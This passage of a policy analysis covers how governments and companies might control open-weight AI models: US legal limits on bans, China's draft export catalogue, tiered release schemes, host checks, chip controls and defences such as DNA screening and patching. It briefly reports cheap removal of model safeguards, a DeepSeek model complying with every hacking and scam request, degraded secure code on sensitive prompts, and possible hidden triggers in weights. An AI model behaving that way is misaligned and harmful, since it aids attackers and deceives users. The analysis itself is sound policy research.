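A developer might also challenge a ban on publishing weights in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker, since an algorithm produces them and nobody can read them as an argument or an explanation. But a ban would also affect researchers who study models and share what they build, and the courts have not settled how far the government could restrict publication.

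American export law has little power over a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights in Beijing. By July 2026, the discussion in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models from particular countries or labelling their origin. In August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A ban by country of origin would limit what Americans do with a foreign model but would not prevent its release.

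### China's draft export catalogue

Chinese rules could matter more, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of controlled exports. It has one list of technologies that companies may not export and another of technologies that they need a licence to export. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports how the commerce ministry says the proposals would apply to AI models.

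| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| Offers a light version that runs on a customer's own device | Not covered |
| Publishes the weights as open source | Covered, with simplified steps such as an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but may qualify for the same simplified steps |
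| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, and needs an ordinary licence |

The draft controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so they restrict private copies most. A foreign bank could rent a restricted model by the token or download a published one, but the developer would need permission to install an unpublished model on the bank's machines.

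China's draft export controls would restrict a model's core technology if it meets any one of three tests, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*: training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model has at least 2 trillion weights, or its ability ranks among the world's top ten. The draft would also restrict models trained on what China classes as "important data" and prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", whatever their size. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have at least 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the top ten. The controls would make little difference to V4-Pro because its weights are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would get no such exemption.

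These tests are awkward to apply. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion weights, and its pretraining probably took less than a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, so only its ranking could make it a restricted model. Rankings differ between benchmarks and change with every major release. In separate entries for hacking technologies, the draft would prohibit the export of AI-driven techniques for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of techniques for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. A general model that can do some of both is hard to place in either category. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

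One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. According to 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), which reproduces the announcement, the requirement also covers exports already under way, and companies must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. These details suit a sale to one customer better than the release of a file that anyone can download.

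Within a week, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives an English version in which the companies "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights, which sounds like official approval. The Chinese text states only that they completed registration, then their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments, so the draft has not stopped China's strongest open-weight releases.

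The comment period ended on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, which leaves the registration rule in force.

As drafted, the licence for open-source releases would be little more than a notification. But officials would hear about each release in advance, and they could make the licence harder to get without a new law. In a summary accompanying *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) described the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights.

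China also has reasons to keep publishing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to those models. Li Zixuan of Z.ai gave a commercial reason in 2025, saying that American customers "just don't accept your API" when the company is Chinese.

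A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the computing power to run them on a threatening scale. This argument is more convincing for a mass campaign than for a single attack. *GLM-5.3*, a German report on the release, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running a compressed copy, and Epoch's Firefox attack cost about $1,000.

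### Sorting models into tiers

Several proposals would replace the choice between publishing and withholding weights with tiers. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish an advanced model's weights only with credible evidence that they can contain its risks. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, would allow most models but keep a "negative list" of dangerous ones.

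| Proposal | What decides the tier | Lower tiers | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Tested risk and demonstrated safety | Publish the weights | Withhold them or restrict access |
| Chen, as described by Cheung and Wang | Strategic importance | File with the regulator; for frontier technology, a security assessment and export controls | Keep closed in principle, or open only within strict limits |
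| Huang, as described by Cheung and Wang | Particular dangerous abilities | Publish the weights | Ban publication |
| China's draft catalogue | Training data, size, computation and ranking | No export controls | Prohibit export if the model was trained on core data; otherwise require a licence, often automatic |

These proposals have different aims. A model can matter strategically to a country without being especially dangerous, so Chen's tiers could protect Chinese companies' technology as well as the public. Huang's list is closer to a safety rule, but it would bar any model whose published parameters could help someone find vulnerabilities, which, read literally, covers almost every good coding model. Özcan's tiers are based most directly on harm, but they depend on worst-case tests, which can show that a model is dangerous more easily than that it is safe.

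No single measure is enough to decide which models' weights may be released. A regulator can check a model's size in minutes, but a limit of 2 trillion weights would miss GLM-5.3. Tests of ability are more relevant, but they are slower and easier to dispute. CNAS warns that without reliable measurements some judgments will be wrong, and that an open model that passes a badly set threshold spreads around the world. As a compromise, regulators could use size, computation or a simple benchmark only to decide which models need a worst-case test, then base the release decision on that test.

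Even a good rule may fail because somebody else publishes. Suppose six developers each build an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they make their judgments independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 percent.

If the developers all use the same flawed test, the chance is lower, but several may publish at once. A national rule does not bind developers elsewhere. If the US government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on 1 December, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranks higher on Raschka's index. A Chinese restriction would have made more difference because it would have removed the leading model.

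This weakens but doesn't eliminate the case for one country acting alone. A developer that holds back a model delays its spread until someone else publishes an equal one, which could take months for the strongest models. Governments could gain more by agreeing on the tests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. Neither is a common rule on releasing weights.

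Restrictions also give power to whoever keeps the weights. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, those companies and their governments decide who may use them, for what and at what price. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that open weights increase competition and keep customers from becoming locked into one provider. Both companies benefit from open weights, since NVIDIA sells chips to people who run their own models and Microsoft rents them servers, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. The letter also acknowledges that published weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer can't control them.

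A tier system would also hinder research. Most of the uses in CSET's study required weights. If regulators withheld the weights of the strongest models, outside researchers would have to study weaker ones and guess whether their findings applied to the strongest. Regulators could preserve some of this research by giving selected laboratories access to the withheld weights. But those laboratories would need strong security, and somebody would have to choose them, a process that would probably exclude unknown students with good ideas.

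Governments outside China and the United States also worry about depending on one supplier, and CNAS (2026) found that countries increasingly see open-weight models as the most practical way to avoid this. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* cautions that uncritical use of Chinese models only replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is milder in one respect, because a country can keep using weights it has already downloaded. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. If Beijing blocked the release of later Qwen versions abroad, Singapore could still run and retrain the model it has, but it would need another supplier for the next one.

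## What can be done once capable weights are in circulation

A criminal who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep it as securely as Singapore can keep its copy of Qwen. Companies and governments can still make further copies harder to get, limit access to the machines that run the largest models, and protect the people and systems an attacker would target. Only protecting those targets works fully against someone who already has the weights and machines to run them.

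### What repositories can do

A repository can remove a model, restrict who downloads it or attach a warning. Removal stops people who would have used the model only because it was easy to find. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Users copied many of the files, and by July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Removal would work better if the large repositories acted on the same day, before anyone had time to make an archive. It also breaks lawful users' software that downloads the model automatically.

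With a gated download, users have to give their names, accept conditions and sometimes wait for approval. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights for anyone to copy. If each of 1,000 approved users has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 63 percent. Gating therefore suits a specialized model with a few dozen users better than a popular one. It also shuts out some honest people, such as students without a university address.

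Labels are aimed at careless users, and a criminal would ignore them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, warned that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A label could tell the clinic which model its assistant is based on. But Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that labelling services as Chinese-made would mean little without published test results. The clinic would learn more from a note that nobody had tested this version's refusals since its last fine-tuning.

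### Hosts and training services

A company that hosts an open-weight model can use the same checks, filters and logs as the provider of a closed one, and a training service can refuse to hand over the weights. These measures would have some effect on criminals, because many rent access to models. For example, the malware that Ukraine reported in 2025 depended on a hosted Qwen model and would have stopped getting answers if the host had cut it off.

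Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls companies that host models the "least-cost avoiders", meaning they can prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. They see new accounts, payments, proxies and patterns of requests long before a regulator does. The argument is strongest for distillation, Stout's main example, because the culprit has to keep using the provider's server. It is weaker for open weights, because even if 19 of 20 hosts check their customers, an attacker can use the twentieth, or rent bare servers and install the model privately. The company that owns those servers knows who is paying but normally can't see the prompts.

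Governments could require server owners to know more about their customers. For example, a January 2026 American rule on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China requires exporters to describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorized remote use and to list the intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Similar checks on every rented server would inconvenience a gang, but it could evade them with a stolen identity or a front company. Honest customers would give up some privacy, and small hosts might struggle to pay staff to run the checks.

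Hosts now check models less than customers may assume. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety testing to the customer. A firm that rents such a model from a well-known cloud company could easily believe that someone had tested it. A rule requiring hosts to publish what they tested, or to state that they tested nothing, would cost hosts little and would help careless customers most.

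### Memory, speed and smaller models

Someone who avoids hosts needs a machine with enough memory. The formula given earlier produces very different answers for different models.

| Model | Memory for the weights | A machine that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,560 GB | Two servers with eight H200 chips each |
| GLM-5.3 at 8 bits | 753 GB | One such server |
| GLM-5.3, heavily compressed | 217 GB | A workstation with 256 GB of ordinary memory |
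| Inkling 2 Mini at 4 bits | 13 GB | A good laptop |

The workstation is cheap but slow. To produce each token, a computer has to read all the weights that the token uses, so its speed can't exceed

tokens per second = memory speed / size of the active weights.

If GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion weights per token, as GLM-5 did, the compressed version reads about 11.5 gigabytes from memory per token. Ordinary memory that delivers 100 gigabytes a second therefore allows at most about nine tokens a second. At that speed, one 75,000-token attempt at a long task would take 2.4 hours, and 3,600 attempts would take nearly a year. A shortage of chips therefore limits how often a small group can attack more than whether it can attack at all. Heavy compression also makes the model less capable.

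The limit does not apply to smaller models. Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on home computers, and that Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026 with official instructions for doing so. No cloud company sees this use. These models are much weaker than GLM-5.3, but each new generation does more with the same memory, so controls on large machines will cover less over time.

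### The American rule of 19 November 2026

The newest US control on computing power concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export bureau said the rule would stop companies from using data centres there to get around existing limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits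 in each operation. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. If those chips reached 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they could repeat GLM-5's pretraining in about nine months. The rule could seriously delay a Chinese company's next large model. But a company that wants only to run a released model, or fine-tune one, can do a great deal below the threshold, and a gang that rents eight chips is nowhere near it.

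The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres that work as one. A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting chips in several unlinked centres, although training one model across them would be difficult. It could also use Chinese or smuggled chips. Gomes cites an American prosecution over a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

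Much of the burden falls on lawful businesses. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement, so a Brazilian cloud company may need a licence for chips that such a competitor can install in the same city without one.

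More controls may follow. In December the House added three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines to its annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Stout thinks chip controls are mostly "expensive speed bumps" that encourage Chinese firms to replace American suppliers. That may be true over a decade, but even a one-year delay is useful if defenders use the extra time.

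### Checks built into chips

One of those bills, the Chip Security Act, would have required exported chips to verify their location when lawmakers introduced it in 2025. A chip can do this by answering a coded message from a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most

d = 200 × t/2 kilometres away.

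If a chip replies to a signal after 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. This could reveal that somebody had moved a chip from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was using a chip still in Malaysia.

Other proposals would check what a chip is doing. In attestation, a secure part of the chip signs a record of the software the chip is running, using a secret key that the owner can't read. A regulator or customer can verify the signature. Gomes favours a more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a protected processor enforces agreed rules. It might, for instance, limit the computing available to any job without a valid record. Gomes argues that governments could then allow open weights to circulate and supervise the machines instead, perhaps through an international body with functions like those of the International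 Atomic Energy Agency.

Such a system could detect a very large training run but would have trouble recognizing a harmful small one. The House committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. At Tinker's price, $3,000 pays for training on about 200 million tokens. A hospital group that trains the model on a billion tokens of medical literature does five times as much training, using the same kinds of calculation. A limit low enough to stop someone from removing the safeguards would also stop the hospital group, unless somebody inspected the data.

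The millions of chips already in use don't have these features, and their owners could keep using them for years. A state could build its own chips or try to tamper with the secure part. Gomes acknowledges both the problem of old hardware and the danger to civil liberties. Another government could use a mechanism designed to block dangerous computing against a newspaper.

### Defences that work whatever the model

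In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committee. DeepSeek's models can be rented or downloaded, but fixing the flaw an attacker needs protects a bank either way, an advantage that defences at the point of harm have over every control on weights.

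Someone who gets a plan for a virus from a model still needs biological material. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and a screening program can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist checks whether the customer has a valid reason for the order. Screening adds cost and can delay legitimate research, and it has gaps because much of it has been voluntary. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies filled them.

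AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognize. In *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported using protein-design models to rewrite toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. A government could require every DNA seller to use updated screening and to share suspicious orders with other sellers. These rules would not stop a state that makes its own DNA, and machines that make DNA in the user's laboratory need separate checks.

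**Software updates.** In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 needed no more than two days to turn a published Firefox fix into an attack, so a user who gets the update after seven days is exposed for at least five. Automatic updates shorten the delay, but a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Hospitals test updates before installing them to avoid such failures, but attackers can exploit the unfixed flaw in the meantime.

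Patching software doesn't stop an attacker who has a working password. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that a hacker used valid credentials to enter the systems of Romania's land registry, then wiped the database and its backups. Officials couldn't record property sales, and the country's property market came to a standstill. A second login check might have kept the hacker out, and a disconnected backup would have limited the damage. The registry could have had both in place without knowing which AI model, if any, the hacker would use.

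**Fraud.** A bank can still stop a payment after a scam message has convinced the victim. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so the receiving bank now has a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. Banks may also delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. Criminals can switch to cryptocurrency or gift cards, and an honest buyer may have a house deposit held up, but the controls apply whether the message came from GLM-5.2, a rented model or a human.

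**Criminal law.** Breaking into a computer is already a crime, however the intruder wrote the code. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, an American executive order signed in June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting computer crimes that involve AI. Prosecution can work against small groups. In July a British court sentenced two members of Scattered Spider, a loose network of young hackers, to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. American prosecutors link the network to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransom payments.

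Those sentences came about two years after the attack, and an open-weight model catches up with a closed one much faster than that. Deterrence is also weaker for teenagers and for criminals in countries that won't arrest them. Prosecutors also have to leave room for legitimate research, because someone testing a system for flaws can look very much like an intruder.

**Defenders can be given earlier access.** Anthropic's Glasswing gave its partners a strong closed model before the weights of any similar model were public, and Uren names a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak. In July the maintainers of the Linux operating system disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, probably found with AI. Finding so many flaws helps only if people can fix them quickly, so the programmes should also pay for repairs. The June executive order also created a voluntary scheme in which developers may give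 the US government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release.

These programmes reach large companies and well-known projects first. A town council with old software won't be invited, though it may benefit when its suppliers are. Open-weight models can help some of those left out. Stout points out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published the automatic bug-finding systems from its AI Cyber Challenge for anyone to use.

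### The American dispute over Chinese models

In the United States, the argument over weights already in circulation has mostly been about Chinese ones. In 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered a public security warning, a rule to protect American supply chains, and an order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed organizations. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these plans.

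Kimi K3 revived the debate over restrictions in July 2026. Six days after Moonshot unveiled the model, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". By September the administration was reportedly weighing liability for hosts again, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). An order imposing that liability could in effect ban a model, because no test can rule out a hidden trigger in its weights. A cautious host would have to guarantee that the model had no such trigger, without being able to verify it, or stop hosting the model.

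Almost 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, because a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few large American providers. Two days later, on 24 July, NVIDIA and 24 other organizations published a letter defending open weights, which did not mention China. They too made an argument about competition, and they added that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use and that the law should deal with unlawful distillation separately. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they sell mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

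Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". But he rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, he instead proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Like Nvidia, Anthropic had money at stake, since cheap open-weight models take away its customers.

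The case for restricting Chinese models rests on security as well as competition. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. It also cites CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing. Running the model on American servers would keep the data away from China but would not remove that behaviour. The article still opposes an immediate ban. It recommends published tests first, then standards, and restrictions only where the evidence supports them. It estimates that $60 million a year would be enough for CAISI to test models regularly.

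The US government has taken narrower action against Chinese models than it has threatened. A defence bill in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, but according to Sharma, every restriction Congress has enacted applies only to the government's own purchases. As of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a September bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. In November, officials were considering making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms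 to disclose Chinese AI use*.

### What a ban would require

Putting the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List would not cut off American access to their models, because the list doesn't stop Americans from downloading a file that a listed company has published. Z.ai is already on the list, yet the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both used its models. This suggests that Axios was wrong to report that listing the laboratories would effectively cut off access.

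Sanctions would face a different obstacle, which is an exemption for information in the law they usually rest on. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president block foreign transactions in a declared emergency, but gives no power to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import of information or informational materials, apart from some items under export controls (American Society of International Law [ASIL], 2021). A court relied on this exemption when it blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok in 2020. The Harvard Law Review compares it with the exception for widely published software in export law, and traces both to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. Courts have not yet decided whether a file of weights counts as informational material, but a president who banned downloads under IEEPA would probably lose at least the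 first round in court.

The government has a better chance of restricting companies that offer access. The Commerce Department can prohibit technology transactions that expose Americans to a foreign adversary. It used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in June 2024 and against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars in January 2025. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the department could use the same power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to Chinese APIs. The department could name developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or define a class of models.

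Congress could also pass a new law. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court relied heavily on TikTok's collection of Americans' data, a reason that doesn't apply to a model running on a private machine. Even if a ban were valid, officials would still have to find the copies. The House committee compares this task with removing Huawei's network equipment, on which the government has spent about $5 billion, and concludes that renamed models would be far harder to trace.

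### Whether restriction makes things worse

Gomes argues that people who lose lawful access to open models will keep using them, or something similar, where nobody can see. The paper cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that their employees were using AI tools the organization had forbidden. The survey is only indirect evidence, because it concerned public chatbots at work, some respondents had suspicions but no proof, and it didn't measure how many other employees had obeyed. A ban on hosting would probably stop most large companies but push a smaller, more determined group onto private machines, and that group is more likely to include the people the ban was meant to stop.

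Countries without their own advanced models would lose more. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. A ministry elsewhere can still download a small model and adapt it to the local language. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever Washington does. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and if American developers stopped publishing theirs, those users would have even more reason to choose Chinese ones.

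Open weights don't guarantee independence. Sharma compares China's AI exports with its earlier sales of telephone networks. In 2006 Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion of Chinese credit for a national network because it came without demands to liberalize the economy, and then needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining power. Model weights are easier to replace than a phone network, but the cloud services, chips and trained staff around them may not be. Sharma concludes that the United States should offer good open models with affordable computing and finance, which, unlike a ban, would give countries like Ethiopia a choice.

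The opposing argument is as much about fairness between developers as about safety. If a law requires tests and safeguards for closed models but exempts open ones, a developer can avoid the requirements by publishing the weights. Customers whose requests are refused by a closed model can download an open one, so the law penalizes the companies that kept some control. MacCarthy (2026) therefore argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* for mandatory safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from.

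That reply is a strong argument against a permanent exemption, but it doesn't justify banning models people already have. Testing a new model before an American company hosts it wouldn't affect Ethiopia's or Brazil's copies. It would also cover models from a Chinese developer that ignores American rules, because the duty would fall on the host. The standard would be difficult to set. If hosts had to show that nobody could remove a model's refusals, every open-weight model would fail, and the test would amount to a ban. A careful company could pass a test of how the model behaves in the hosted service with the host's filters switched on.

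### Options for three kinds of user

The value of each measure depends on who it is meant to stop. The table covers a careless company that obeys rules it knows about, a criminal group with a few skilled members and thousands of dollars, and a state with its own chips, laboratories and intelligence service. The entries are judgments based on the mechanisms above, because few of these measures have had a real test against open-weight models.

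| Option | Careless company | Small criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or gate a model | Usually enough to make it choose another | A delay until it finds a copy | No effect |
| Label models with test results | Useful if someone reads the label | No effect | No effect |
| Checks by hosts and training services | Catch many mistakes | Stop some; others change host or use a private copy | Little effect |
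| Limits on advanced chips | Higher costs in some countries | Little effect, because it needs few chips | Slow down training and large-scale use |
| Checks built into new chips | Could enforce agreed limits | Older chips and small models avoid them | Weak if it makes its own chips |
| Ban on hosting Chinese models | Moves it to another model | Little effect, because it can use a private copy | Little effect on its own use |
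| DNA-order screening | Catches improper orders | Blocks many orders if all sellers take part | Weak if it makes its own DNA |
| Faster patching | Protects it and its customers | Closes the flaws it relies on most | Leaves secret flaws and stolen passwords |
| Fraud controls | Catch some mistaken payments | Reduce its income | Help only against theft through banks |
| Criminal law | Some incentive to take care | Effective where police can make arrests | Rarely reaches officials |
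| Early access for defenders | Gets safer software from its suppliers | Leaves fewer easy flaws | Removes some flaws it was saving |
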